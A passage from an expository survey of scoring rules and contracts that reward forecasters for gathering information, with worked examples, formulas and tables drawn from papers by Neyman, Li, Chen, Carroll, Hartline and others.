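Li and colleagues consider the lack of strictness unimportant, because the designer can mix in a small amount of a strictly proper rule. The mixture is strictly proper, its payments stay between 0 and 1, and its gain can be as close to the best one as the designer likes. This is true, but it doesn't establish how strong the added incentive to report exactly is.

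In the example with a prior of 0.5 and posteriors of 0.4 and 0.6, if the quadratic rule makes up a share w of the mixture, the gain is 0.10 − 0.09w. A report that is wrong by a distance d, on the same side of the corner, lowers the agent's expected score by w × d². The table gives the amounts when a full score is worth $1,000.

| Share of the quadratic rule | Gain from seeing the evidence | Cost of reporting 70% when believing 60% |
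|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $0.00 |
| 1% | $99.10 | $0.10 |
| 10% | $91.00 | $1.00 |
| 50% | $55.00 | $5.00 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $10.00 |

A share of 1% takes less than a dollar from the incentive to look, and it is enough to make an agent who cares only about her expected pay report exactly. But a ten-point exaggeration then costs her only ten cents, when up to $1,000 is at stake. A forecaster who wants to seem a little more confident than she is, or who can't be bothered to work out whether she believes 60% or 70%, will hardly notice that penalty. To make the same exaggeration cost her even $5, the principal has to give up almost half of the incentive to look, because in this example each dollar added to the penalty takes nine dollars from that incentive.

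The mixture gives the analyst even less reason to do further work that would make her report more exact. Suppose the launch analyst's interviews have raised her belief to 80%, and a follow-up survey would move it to 70% or 90% with equal chances. The V-shaped part of the rule adds nothing to her expected pay for doing the survey, because she would back a profit after either result. The quadratic part adds the variance of 0.01 times its share, which again comes to ten cents if the share is 1%. This problem cannot arise in Li and colleagues' model, because a single act of effort delivers the whole posterior. But an analyst who can stop partway will do the survey only if it costs her almost nothing, or if it might bring her belief back below 50%.

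## Rules that keep a forecaster collecting evidence

Most forecasters can review the evidence they have before deciding whether to gather more. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies such an agent in a setting simple enough to solve. A coin has an unknown probability p of landing heads, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The agent must state the probability that the coin's next flip will land heads. Before she answers, she may flip the coin herself at a cost of c per flip, deciding after each flip whether to continue.

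The model fits some real forecasting quite well. To predict which of two advertisements people will click, a company can pay members of the public, one at a time, to choose between them. Weather services run a simulation of the atmosphere from perhaps five to 100 slightly different starting points, and each run takes computing time. If 60% of the runs produce rain, they forecast roughly a 60% chance of rain.

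After n flips with k heads, the agent believes the next flip will land heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if she had seen one head and one tail before she began. This probability is 50% before any flips, 67% after a single head, and 75% after eight heads in ten flips. If she never flips and reports 50%, she misses the coin's true probability by 25 percentage points on average. Neyman and colleagues look for the scoring rule that minimizes the average error in her report.

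### What one more flip is worth

Suppose the agent has flipped n times and now believes q. Another head would raise her belief by (1 − q)/(n + 3), and a tail would lower it by q/(n + 3). The variance of her next belief is therefore q(1 − q)/(n + 3)². Under a smooth rule, the information gain is about half of G″ times that variance, so

gain from the next flip ≈ q(1 − q)G″(q) / (2(n + 3)²).

(Neyman and colleagues write R for the expected-score function G.) Each flip moves the belief less than the one before, and the gain shrinks with the square of the number of flips. After many flips, q is close to p and the 3 hardly matters. Setting the gain equal to the cost c then gives the point at which she stops:

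number of flips ≈ √(p(1 − p)G″(p) / (2c)).

If a quadratic rule is scaled so that G″ is 24 everywhere and each flip costs 0.0001, the formula gives √(0.25 × 24/0.0002) = √30,000, or about 173 flips, for a fair coin. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it gives about 104.

This calculation assumes that the agent looks only one flip ahead. She might do better to make a flip that costs more than it is expected to earn her by itself, if it could lead to profitable later flips. Neyman and colleagues prove that under smooth rules, when flips are cheap, an agent who plans ahead makes almost the same number of flips as one who doesn't. Their proof requires G to bend by at least some minimum amount at every belief, and the bend must not change too abruptly from one belief to the next. The quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules all meet these conditions.

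The V-shaped rule, which is best for a single known piece of evidence, does not qualify, because its G is straight everywhere except at the corner. With the corner at one half, the rule pays the agent a dollar if she correctly names heads or tails. She wins half the time without flipping. After one flip she names the side that came up and wins two thirds of the time, so the first flip earns her an average of 16.7 cents. A second flip adds nothing, since it either confirms her answer or leaves her undecided. Even if she knew p exactly, she would win only 75% of the time, so all later flips together can add no more than 8.3 cents.

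As with the launch analyst's follow-up survey, those later flips raise her expected pay under the V-shaped rule only if they might reverse her answer. Suppose she has seen eight heads in ten flips. The next six flips can't make her switch to tails, and the seventh can do so only if all seven land tails. She puts the chance of heads at 75%, but the coin's true probability could easily be 65% or 85%. Learning it exactly would now add less than half a cent to her expected pay under the V-shaped rule. It would add 1.4 cents under the quadratic rule, which also pays between zero and one dollar.

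### Putting the rules on the same scale

Doubling the payments under any rule buys more flips, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. Neyman and colleagues set the scale so that an agent who reports 50% always receives nothing, and an agent who knows p exactly expects to earn 1 on average over all the coins she might face. When flips are cheap, the agent learns p almost exactly, so the principal spends about the same under every rule. For the quadratic rule, this scale gives G(x) = 12(x − ½)², and hence the figure of 24 for G″.

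The agent's error follows from her number of flips. After n flips, the share of heads typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Substituting the stopping formula for n turns this into (2c × p(1 − p)/G″(p))^(1/4). Averaging over all coins leads to what Neyman and colleagues call the incentivization index of a rule:

Ind = ∫₀¹ (x(1 − x)/G″(x))^(1/4) dx.

They prove that as c goes to zero,

average error ≈ √(2/π) × 2^(1/4) × Ind × c^(1/4),

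where the two constants multiply to about 0.95. A rule with a lower index therefore gives a smaller average error once flips are cheap enough. They also derive the rule with the lowest index of all. The table gives their index for that rule and three standard ones, along with the number of flips that the stopping formula implies at a cost of 0.0001.

| Rule | Index (lower is better) | Flips, fair coin | Flips, coin that lands heads 90% of the time |
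|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for average error | 0.253 | 123 | 241 |
| Logarithmic | 0.260 | 161 | 161 |
| Quadratic | 0.279 | 173 | 104 |
| Spherical | 0.296 | 184 | 76 |

The rules with a lower index lead the agent to flip fair coins less and lopsided coins more. Under the logarithmic rule, G″ is proportional to 1/(x(1 − x)), which cancels the p(1 − p) in the stopping formula, so she makes the same number of flips whatever the coin's bias. The optimal rule goes further in this direction, leaving her with a larger average error on a fair coin than the quadratic rule does (3.6 percentage points against 3.0) and a smaller one on the 90% coin (1.5 against 2.3). This is a good trade because a bend in G at 0.9 raises the expected score only for agents whose beliefs lie beyond 0.9. Few coins produce such beliefs, so the principal can make the bend sharper there for the same increase in the average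 score.

The ranking depends on what the principal must hold fixed. The normalisation fixes the average payment but doesn't limit any single one. Under the normalised quadratic rule, the agent can earn at most 3 and lose as much as 9. Under the logarithmic rule and the optimal rule, her losses have no limit. If the principal must keep all payments within a fixed range, he can use neither, and the quadratic rule also loses its advantage over the spherical one. The normalised spherical payments span only about 9.6, compared with 12 for the quadratic, and stretching them to span 12 lowers the spherical index from 0.296 to 0.280.

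### Sixteen times the stakes for half the error

Multiplying all the payments by 16 has the same effect on the agent as dividing the cost of a flip by 16. This only halves the error, because the error varies with the fourth root of the cost. The fourth root combines two square roots. The gain from another flip falls with the square of the number already made, so the agent makes only four times as many flips when the payments are 16 times as large. The error in an estimate falls with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many flips halves the error. To cut the error to a tenth, the principal would have to pay 10,000 times as much.

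Choosing a better rule improves accuracy modestly. Switching from the spherical rule, the worst in the table, to the optimal rule, the best, reduces the average error by about 15%, and switching from the quadratic rule to the optimal one reduces it by about 9%. But because the error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the payment, a principal who kept the spherical rule would have to pay nearly twice as much to match the optimal rule's accuracy, and one who kept the quadratic rule would have to pay nearly 50% more. The choice of rule therefore affects his budget more than his forecasts, provided that the agent can bear the losses.

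These results hold strictly only as the cost goes to zero, so Neyman and colleagues simulated an agent's behaviour at larger costs under the quadratic, logarithmic and optimal rules.

| Cost per flip | Average error: quadratic | Average error: logarithmic | Average error: optimal | Average flips (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.162 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 2.3, 2.3, 2.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.114 | 0.109 | 0.111 | 6.1, 6.7, 7.2 |
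| 0.01 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.080 | 12, 13, 15 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0265 | 0.0248 | 0.0241 | 135, 157, 193 |

When the agent makes only two or three flips, the errors are 8% to 16% larger than the formula predicts, and the three rules perform similarly. The formula becomes more accurate as the cost falls, coming within 6% by a cost of 0.01 and within 1% by 0.0001. The optimal rule performed best at seven of the eight costs tested, and the logarithmic rule did slightly better at 0.03. At a cost of 0.0001, the longest run under the quadratic rule was 171 flips. This is close to the formula's 173 for a fair coin, which is the kind of coin that keeps the agent flipping longest under this rule.

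Because a principal might also care more about large errors than small ones, Neyman and colleagues repeat the analysis for the average of the error raised to higher powers. The logarithmic rule is close to the best for the fourth power, the quadratic rule for the sixteenth, and the spherical rule for even higher powers. For the plain average and the average squared error, a less familiar rule has an index within 1% of the best. It pays −√((1 − q)/q) when the agent gave probability q to what happened. In his thesis, Neyman concludes that for every measure of error they considered, some relatively well-known rule is very close to optimal. A principal who knows which errors he minds most therefore has little need for a specially designed rule in this setting.

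### Choosing the sample size in advance

Neyman and colleagues believe that Kent Osband, in 1989, was the first to consider scoring rules as contracts for gathering information. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* (Clemen, 2002) treats a rule as an agreement between a decision maker and an expert, and builds on the fact that strictly proper rules reward greater expertise as well as honesty. Such a contract is easiest to analyse if the expert fixes her sample size before she sees any results, as she must when she commissions a survey.

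In the coin model, an agent who commits to n flips under the normalised quadratic rule expects a score of n/(n + 2). At a cost of 0.0001 per flip, she does best with 139 flips. An agent who watches the tally and decides when to stop makes nearly as many under this rule, 135 on average, but she makes more flips on fair coins and fewer on biased ones. She flips a fair coin about 170 times and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time about 100 times. Neyman and colleagues leave open which rule is best for an agent who must commit in advance.

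### When the evidence may never turn up

An analyst searching a company's records for a hidden liability may find nothing for weeks and then find the document that matters. Li and Libgober (2023) study this kind of search in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*. In each period, the agent can search at a fixed cost, with some chance of finding a piece of evidence, after which there is nothing more to learn. The principal can't see whether she searches or what she finds. He must keep every payment between 0 and 1, and he wants her to keep searching for as long as possible. Li and Libgober ask whether he can achieve this by scoring a single final report or needs a contract whose terms change over time.

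Suppose 80% of companies like this one have a hidden liability. If it exists, each week of reading has a 20% chance of uncovering it, and a week's work costs the analyst $30. As weeks pass and she finds nothing, her belief that the liability exists falls from 80% to 62% after four weeks and 46% after seven. A V-shaped rule with its corner at the prior pays her $1,000 if she correctly says there is no liability and $250 if she correctly says there is one. In the first week, she has a 16% chance of finding the liability, and that chance is worth $40 to her. After five weeks of finding nothing, the chance falls to about 11% and is worth only $28, less than the cost of another week's work, so she stops.

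The principal can keep her searching by moving the corner. If he raises the $250 to $333, the corner moves to 75%, and she will search for up to eight weeks. But if he raises it to $500, she won't search at all, because she can expect $400 by reporting a liability immediately and at most $390, after costs, by searching. A corner at the prior gives her the strongest reason to begin, but too weak a reason to continue once her belief has moved away from it. If the corner is instead at the belief where the principal would like her to stop, she may never begin. The best V for the whole search can therefore have its corner between the prior and that belief.

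A single final score is enough in this example because finding the document settles the question. Li and Libgober prove that whenever every possible finding is conclusive, some V-shaped rule keeps the agent searching as long as any contract could. The same is true when she learns nothing from a fruitless search, because her belief then stays at the prior until she finds something, and the V's corner should stay there throughout. A single final score also suffices if only one kind of evidence can turn up, such as a warning sign that makes a liability more likely without proving it. But the best rule may then have to do more than reward a correct guess.

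Suppose a rule pays $1,000 for correctly predicting either outcome, and a warning sign found late in the search leaves the analyst at 50%. Either bet is then worth $500 to her. The principal could add a third option that pays $600 whatever the outcome. Her late discovery is now worth $600, which gives her more reason to start searching. The option won't tempt an analyst who believes 80% or 20%, because she can already expect $800 from one of the two bets. But an analyst whose fruitless search has brought her down to 50% may be tempted to stop and take the $600. The option therefore helps only if her incentive at that point exceeds what she needs to keep searching. This can happen in Li and Libgober's model, because under the best V her incentive may be just sufficient at the beginning and end of the search but more than sufficient in the middle.

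A single final score can motivate less searching than a contract with changing terms when evidence may turn up on either side, none of it is conclusive, and a fruitless search changes the agent's belief only slowly. In one numerical example, the event has a prior probability of two thirds and the agent has ten periods in which to search. If the event is going to happen, each period has a one in three chance of producing evidence for it and a one in ten chance of producing evidence against it. If it isn't, the chances are one in ten for evidence in favor and one in five for evidence against. A contract with changing terms can keep the agent searching through all ten periods when each costs up to 0.049 of the maximum payment, compared with about 0.041 for the best single final score.

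The changing contract in this example starts with generous terms for an agent who reports evidence against the event and makes them less generous over time. The early terms encourage her to begin, and the later cuts make it less attractive to stop and report without looking further. A single final score cannot do this, because an agent who found her evidence late could claim the terms meant for an early discovery. If payments rose over time instead, she could stop searching or hide a discovery and wait for the better terms, because her findings are private. To use a changing contract, the principal has to take reports as the work goes on, which is easier with an employee than with a consultant who delivers one report on an agreed date. Li and Libgober show that with only two periods a single final score does just as well, so a changing contract isn't worth the trouble for a search that short.

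## Designing a rule without knowing what can be learned

A conference reviewer can read a paper before judging it, or she can judge it by its length, its references and the grammar of its introduction. The programme chair wants a scoring rule that gives her enough reason to read it, but he may not know her first impression, how far reading would shift it, or how much she values her time. The earlier designs relied on such knowledge. The V-shaped rule must have its corner at the agent's prior, and the ranking of rules for coin flippers holds only when evidence arrives like coin flips.

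The reviewer example comes from Chen and Yu's *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, which confirms that the V-shaped rule is still the best in the worst case when the principal knows the prior but not the evidence. Designing a rule is harder when he doesn't know the prior.

### One rule for every prior

Suppose a principal who knew everything could design a rule, with payments between 0 and 1, whose information gain is c. Li and colleagues prove that the quadratic rule, which uses none of that knowledge, always gains at least c². They first show that evidence with only two possible posteriors is the hardest case. If several posteriors lie on the same side of the prior, replacing them with their average leaves the best gain unchanged and cannot raise the gain under any other rule.

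For a yes/no event, the rest takes a few lines. Let the evidence raise the agent's belief by b or lower it by a. The quadratic rule gains the variance, which is ab. The best rule gains c = ab/((a + b)M), where M is the prior probability of the likelier outcome. Therefore

quadratic gain / c² = M²(a + b)²/(ab).

M is at least one half, and (a + b)² is at least 4ab, so the ratio is at least 1. It equals 1 when the prior is 0.5 and the evidence moves the belief equally far in both directions.

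If a full score is worth $1,000, the quadratic rule may pay the agent only $10 where the best rule would pay $100, and only 10 cents where the best rule would pay $10. Li and colleagues also prove that the quadratic rule achieves at least a fraction σ of the best gain, where σ is the standard deviation of the posterior. If the evidence moves her belief by 20 percentage points in either direction, σ is 0.2, so she gets at least a fifth of what the best rule would pay.

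Other fixed rules can't do much better. Li and colleagues show that for every fixed rule, there is some prior and some evidence for which the best rule gains c and the fixed rule gains at most 32c². For weak evidence, their bound is close to 8c². The bound arises because the slope of G can rise by at most 2 in total if every payment must lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the evidence moves the belief up or down by 0.05, and divide the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal stretches. At least one stretch contains no more than a tenth of the total rise in slope. If the agent's prior lies in the middle of that stretch, the rise elsewhere adds nothing, and the gain is at most 0.005. The quadratic rule gains 0.0025 wherever the prior lies, while a V-shaped G with its corner at the prior would gain between 0.026 and 0.05.

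When evidence is weak, most of the loss comes from not knowing the prior, and a better fixed rule can't recover that loss. A principal who expects weak evidence may do better trying to learn what agents believe before they gather evidence than refining the rule.

### Guarding against a list of possibilities

Often the principal can at least list the combinations of prior and evidence that he considers possible. Chen and Yu have him choose the rule with the largest minimum gain across that list. They treat this as a contest in which he picks a rule and an opponent picks the combination that gives it the smallest gain.

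Suppose each payment must lie between zero and $1,000, and the agent's prior is either 0.4 or 0.6. Either way, the evidence would move her belief up or down by ten points. A V with its corner at 0.4 pays an agent with that prior $83 for looking, but pays the other agent nothing for it. A V with its corner at 0.5 pays neither agent anything for looking, because the evidence can't move either one's belief past 0.5. The best rule offers three choices: $1,000 if the event happens, $1,000 if it doesn't, or $600 either way. An agent with a prior of 0.4 expects $600 if she doesn't look. If she looks, she expects $700 when her belief falls to 0.3 and $600 when it rises to 0.5, so looking earns her $50 on average. By symmetry, the other agent also gains $50. The quadratic rule would pay each of them $10 for looking.

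For any finite list, Chen and Yu find the best rule with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. This works because the gains depend only on the height of G at the listed priors and posteriors. The program chooses those heights, keeping G convex and payments within the limit, and joins them with straight lines. For some infinite lists, such as every prior between 1% and 99%, they run the program on a fine grid of priors and bound the resulting error.

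As the list comes to include more and more of the possible priors, two familiar smooth rules become optimal. Chen and Yu prove this in the first version of their work for agents who can keep collecting evidence, so that each new piece changes the belief only slightly. Here they require G, the expected payment of an honest agent, to lie between 0 and 1, but they don't limit individual payments.

Suppose the principal knows only that the next piece of evidence will have some minimum variance, whatever the agent's current belief. The gain is about half of G″ times that variance, so it is smallest where G″ is smallest. To make this worst case as good as possible, the principal should keep G″ constant. A curve with G″ equal to 8 everywhere rises from 0 in the middle to 1 at both ends, filling the permitted range. This is the quadratic rule, suitably scaled, and any other smooth curve within the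 limits has G″ below 8 somewhere.

Now suppose that the evidence comes from coin flips. The gain from another flip then depends on q(1 − q)G″(q), where q is the current belief, and the guarantee is largest when this is equal at all beliefs, as it is under the logarithmic rule. After n flips, the next one gains about 0.72/(n + 3)² under the logarithmic rule at any belief. Under the quadratic rule, the 0.72 becomes 1 at a belief of 50%, 0.36 at 90% and 0.04 at 99%. The quadratic rule pays more for beliefs between about 24% and 76%, but the guarantee depends on the extremes. (The logarithmic rule came second in the coin model of Neyman and colleagues because they minimised the average error, which is a different goal.)

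A cap on every payment would exclude the logarithmic rule, because its losses have no limit. Scaled to fit Chen and Yu's limits, the rule pays 1 + log₂ q when the agent gave probability q to what happened. She owes 5.6 times the maximum expected payment if q was 1%, and 9 times if it was 0.1%. The quadratic rule loses at most 3 on this scale, so the principal can shrink it to fit any cap.

Chen and Yu also compared four rules by simulation, again limiting only the expected payment. In their test, the evidence reveals the truth with some fixed probability and is otherwise a random draw from the prior. The prior can be anything from 1% to 99%. The table gives each rule's worst-case gain.

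| Rule | Evidence reveals the truth 25% of the time | Evidence reveals the truth 2.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program on a grid of priors | 0.0149 | 0.00006 |
| Logarithmic | 0.0094 | 0.00028 |
| Quadratic | 0.0024 | 0.00002 |
| V-shaped, corner at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The program's rule does better when the evidence is stronger. With the weaker evidence, it does much worse than the logarithmic rule, because its curve has 51 corners and an agent whose prior falls between two of them gains almost nothing. Chen and Yu's error bound allows a shortfall of up to 0.04, more than a hundred times the gains in the last column. For weak evidence, a principal would need a much finer grid, or could use the logarithmic rule if his agents can bear the losses.

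### Paying a share of what the decision earns

All of these rules maximise the expert's incentive to gather information. *Robust incentives for information acquisition* (Carroll, 2019) instead considers a principal who wants to maximise his profit, which is what his decision earns minus what he pays the expert. He knows some of the experiments she could run and what they cost her, but thinks she may have others. He judges each contract by the expected profit it guarantees him, whatever those other experiments are. Both parties care only about their average payoffs, and payments cannot be negative.

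The approach extends an earlier result about ordinary work. Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) shows that a principal who fears unforeseen actions does best, very generally, by paying a fixed share of output. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* gives an example of a worker who can produce 90 on average at a cost to herself of 10. If she gets a third of the output, she nets 30 − 10 = 20. She will do something else only if it also leaves her with at least 20, so her average pay will be at least 20 whatever she does. The principal keeps twice what he pays her, so he is sure of at least 40 on average. A third is the best share in this example; a quarter would guarantee 37.5 and a half only 35.

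For an expert who supplies information, the best contract is what Carroll calls a restricted-investment contract. It works as follows.

1. The principal selects some of the decisions open to him and puts them on a menu.
2. After her research, the expert tells him which of all his possible decisions is best, and which decision on the menu is best.
3. He takes the decision that is best overall.
4. Once the outcome is known, he pays her a fixed share of what her choice from the menu would have earned, plus an adjustment that depends only on the outcome.

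The adjustment keeps her pay from falling below zero, and a shorter menu can make the adjustment cheaper. Suppose a fund manager is considering shares in a company whose drug has a 50% chance of approval. He can stay out, or buy a stake that gains $500,000 if the regulator approves the drug and loses $500,000 if it doesn't. He can also borrow to buy a larger stake, which gains $600,000 or loses $1.5 million. The larger stake is best only if the chance of approval is above 91%. He knows that his analyst can do research that costs her $4,000 and will move the chance of approval to either 80% or 20%.

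If he pays her 10% and the menu includes the larger stake, he must add $150,000 whenever the regulator rejects the drug, to cover her share of the possible loss. If the menu contains only staying out and the ordinary stake, he needs to add only $50,000. The research raises her expected pay by $15,000 under either menu, but the shorter menu saves him $50,000 on average. Under the shorter menu, she receives $50,000 if her choice turns out to be right and nothing otherwise, so the contract is a V-shaped scoring rule with its corner at 50%.

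With the known research, the analyst is right 80% of the time, so she earns $40,000 and keeps $36,000 after her costs. She'll use another method only if it also leaves her at least $36,000 after costs. The adjustment averages $25,000 whatever she does, so at least $11,000 must come from her 10% share, and her choices from the menu must be worth at least $110,000 to the manager. After paying her $36,000, he is left with at least $74,000. The worst case is a method that costs her nothing and is right 72% of the time. With the larger stake on the menu, he could guarantee himself at most $34,000 by adjusting the share.

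The manager can't list her alternatives, so her pay must follow the value of her choices. If her pay could rise when that value didn't, she might know an experiment that earned her more and him less. Carroll proves, under quite general conditions, that no other kind of contract guarantees him more.

### Finding the rule by trial

A principal who repeatedly hires for the same kind of task can learn from experience. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a principal who announces a new scoring rule in each round. The agent then picks one of K levels of effort, reports a belief, and collects her payment when the outcome is known. At the start, the principal doesn't know what each level costs the agent or what it reveals.

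The OSRL-UCB algorithm treats the effort levels like slot machines with unknown payouts. It uses past rounds to estimate the beliefs that each level tends to produce and how much more or less that level costs the agent than the others. It then calculates the highest profit the principal could make from each level if the truth were as favourable as the data allow, and picks the level with the highest figure, so that levels the principal knows little about get tried. Because the agent might still choose another level if the cost estimates are slightly off, the algorithm adjusts the rule conservatively until she will very probably choose the intended one.

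Chen and colleagues measure its performance by regret, the total profit lost compared with using the best rule from the beginning. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret over T rounds is at most proportional to T^(2/3) times K² times the number of different observations the agent might make. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes. The bound on average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

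The principal in this model can see which effort level the agent chose, although he pays her only according to her report and the outcome. Knowing the effort behind each report removes much of the difficulty of hidden effort. The model also assumes that the agent considers only the current round. An agent who expected to be hired again could hold back effort at first to make her costs look high and so obtain better terms later.

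A successor from 2025, *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification*, presents algorithms for finding a nearly optimal rule with high probability instead of limiting losses along the way. One is for a principal who fixes the confidence he wants, and the other is for a principal who is limited to a set number of rounds.

### What it costs to plan for the worst

The worst case depends on which cases the principal puts on his list. If he includes evidence that reveals nothing, every rule has a worst-case gain of zero, so the worst-case standard gives him no basis for choosing among them. He therefore has to limit how weak the evidence and how extreme the prior can be, and the choice of rule depends heavily on the least favourable case he allows.

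A larger guaranteed gain is also useless if it falls short of the agent's cost. In the example with priors of 0.4 and 0.6, suppose nine in ten agents have the lower prior. If looking costs $40, the menu of three choices gets everyone to look, while the V with its corner at 0.4 gets nine in ten. If looking costs $60, the V still gets nine in ten to look, but the menu gets nobody. Maximising the smallest gain makes sense for a teacher who needs every student to work and believes the cost is low enough. A principal who is content for most agents to look should use what he knows about how common each prior is.

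The fund manager faces a similar choice. If he were certain that the known research was the analyst's only method, he could cut her prize for being right from $50,000 to just over $13,300, barely enough to cover her effort. The table shows his expected profit under that contract and under shares of 5% and 10%, with and without a free shortcut that she also has but he doesn't know about.

| Accuracy of the free shortcut | 10% share | 5% share | Prize that just covers the known research |
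|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut exists | $110,000 | $130,000 | $139,000 |
| 51% | $110,000 | $130,000 | −$2,000 |
| 60% | $110,000 | $130,000 | $42,000 |
| 68% | $110,000 | $73,000 | $81,000 |
| Just over 72% | $74,000 | $92,000 | $100,000 |

The smallest prize is risky because the analyst gains almost nothing from doing the research, so even a nearly worthless shortcut can tempt her to skip it. A 10% share protects the manager from that and has the highest guarantee, $74,000 against $54,000 for a 5% share. But the 5% share does better in every row except one. The 10% share beats it only if the analyst has a shortcut that is right between 64% and 72% of the time, so the manager should choose the 10% share only if he has reason to expect a shortcut of about that quality.

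## Scoring several questions together

One piece of research often helps answer many questions. Suppose the director asks the launch analyst about ten planned products, each with a 50% chance of making a profit. The analyst can read the company's market research, a single task that covers all ten. For each product, independently of the others, she has a one in ten chance of learning whether it will make a profit, and otherwise learns nothing about it. The director can pay her at most $1,000 in total.

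He might score each forecast with the best rule for a single question, which at a prior of 0.5 pays for a correct guess, and then average the ten scores. Each product then determines $100 of her payment. Settling one raises her chance of winning that $100 from one half to certainty, which is worth $50, and she can expect to settle one product in ten. So the reading earns her an extra $50, or 0.05 of the maximum payment. Averaging ten quadratic scores would halve that gain. Most of the $1,000 depends on products she has learned nothing about, and she wins or loses that part by luck whether she reads or not.

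Li and colleagues propose that the agent should do her research first and then choose which question counts. The analyst picks one product, and the director pays her the full $1,000 if her forecast for it is right. If the reading has settled at least one product, she picks that one and is sure of the money. If it has settled none, she picks any product and wins half the time, just as she would have without reading. The gain is therefore

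½ × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.33,

or $326, more than six times what averaging gives her. She must be free to choose after the work. If she had to name the product beforehand, or if the director drew one at random, the gain would fall back to $50.

The scheme remains proper because the forecaster does best by picking the question on which she expects the highest score and answering it honestly. A director who wants all ten forecasts can ask for them and then score only the one whose expected score, calculated from her reports, is highest. But the forecaster then has little reason to take care over the other nine.

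With n questions, each settled with probability 1/n, averaging gains only 1/(2n), while letting the agent choose gains at least 0.316 however large n is. For a hundred questions, the gains are $5 and $317. Li and colleagues prove that the loss from averaging can grow in proportion to the number of questions, but no faster. In this example, the evidence is as likely to move the agent's beliefs a given distance one way as the other. When that is true, no proper rule that asks for a probability on each question gains more within the same cap than choosing does. Otherwise, choosing still achieves at least an eighth of the best possible gain, even if the answers are related to one another. The designer only needs to know the prior for each question.

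An eighth is a weak guarantee, but choosing never does worse than averaging when the work is a single job. An agent's best expected score among ten questions is at least as high as her average over the ten. The single-question rules can also be set so that an agent who hasn't looked expects one half on every question, so choosing gains her nothing unless she looks. The advantage of choosing over averaging depends on how much the work reveals. If the reading settled each product with probability 80%, the analyst would earn $400 for the reading under averaging and $500 under choosing.

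### Studying one easy question and ignoring the rest

If the analyst has to research each product separately, she can stop as soon as she has one certain answer, because that answer already earns her $1,000. And if one of the ten products is easy to judge, she'll research that one and ignore the rest. This objection is sound, but its importance depends on how hard the questions are.

Suppose she decides at the start how many products to research. Researching the tenth helps her only if she finds nothing about the other nine. When each product has a 10% chance of yielding an answer, the other nine all fail 39% of the time, so the tenth is worth 0.39 × $50, or about $19, compared with $5 under averaging. When each has a 50% chance, the other nine almost never all fail, so the tenth is worth 49 cents, compared with $25 under averaging.

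*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies agents who choose how much effort to put into each question. One of its scoring rules pays the agent in full if she answers at least a required number of questions and gets all of her answers right, and nothing otherwise. If she knows too few answers, she can guess the rest, but each guess halves her chance of being paid. Requiring only one right answer is the same as letting her choose which question is scored.

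The table gives the most that research on each product could cost while the analyst still finds it worthwhile to research all ten.

| Rule | Research settles each question 10% of the time | Research settles each question 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten scores | $5 | $25 |
| One right answer | $19 | $0.49 |
| Five right answers | $5 | $73 |

Requiring five answers works well when someone can expect to find about five, but if she can expect to find only one, she has little reason to start because she is so unlikely to reach five.

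Requiring five answers also weakens the objection about the easy question, because she still needs four more after answering it. But she may still look for the five easiest questions, and if she works on one question at a time, she will stop after the fifth success. A principal who requires only one answer can instead leave the easy question out. In Hartline and colleagues' method, he chooses which questions to score by comparing each one's value to him with the probability that research will settle it, subject to a limit on the sum of those probabilities. An easy question uses up much of that limit, so he includes it only if he badly wants it answered.

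With many questions, the principal can go back to adding up scores if he raises the reward and penalty on each question and cuts off the total at the cap. Suppose there are a hundred questions and research has a 10% chance of settling each one. An agent who knows nothing expects $500, and under averaging each right answer adds $5 to that. But she will almost never find more than 20 answers, so the principal can start from $500, add $25 for each right answer, subtract $25 for each wrong one, and keep the total between zero and $1,000. Research on each question is then worth about $2.50 to her instead of 50 cents.

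Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of these two designs, the capped sum and the required number of right answers, always achieves at least 1/1091 of the best possible value to the principal. This bound matters in theory because it doesn't shrink as questions are added, but it isn't a forecast of how well the rules perform.

The result also assumes that research on a question either settles it or reveals nothing, and it doesn't carry over to research that yields only hints. Suppose research on a question costs $2.50. In the first case, it settles the question 1% of the time. In the second, it always moves the agent's belief from 50% to either 49.5% or 50.5%. With only one question, the best rule would pay her $5 for either kind of research. With many questions, a principal who requires one right answer can get her to research 69 in the first case. In the second, a bound in the same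 work implies that no rule can get her to research more than four, because an agent who has done no research can too easily imitate one who has collected faint hints.

### Peer grading

Courses with peer-reviewed homework prompted Li and colleagues' work. In these courses, the instructor can list several points to check, such as whether a proof by induction includes its base case, and the student reviewer gives a probability for each. Reading a submission is roughly a single task that helps with every point, so the choice rule should give students a strong reason to read it.

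The priors in a classroom are rarely one half. Suppose one submission in ten lacks the base case. As in the earlier example with a prior of 0.9, the V-shaped rule gives a reader who finds the base case missing nine times the gain of one who confirms that it is there, so anyone who spots the mistake will choose to be scored on it. This rewards reading efficiently, but a student who receives a flawless submission may earn little, however carefully she reads it.

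Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, compared such rules with an instructor's judgement, using past reviews from two undergraduate algorithms classes with 23 and 24 students. They ranked the students by average score under each rule and measured how well each ranking correlated with the one given by the instructor's grades for the same numerical reviews, where 1 means identical rankings. In the two classes, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.72 for averaged quadratic scores, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the choice rule. The instructor seems to have looked at every part of a review, whereas the choice rule counts only the most surprising part.

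So the rule with the weaker incentive in theory produces the grades that instructors find more natural. Wu and Hartline rescored reviews that students had already written, so their comparison does not show which rule makes students read more carefully. To measure effort, an instructor would have to announce different rules to different students and compare their reviews.

### Turning a written review into claims

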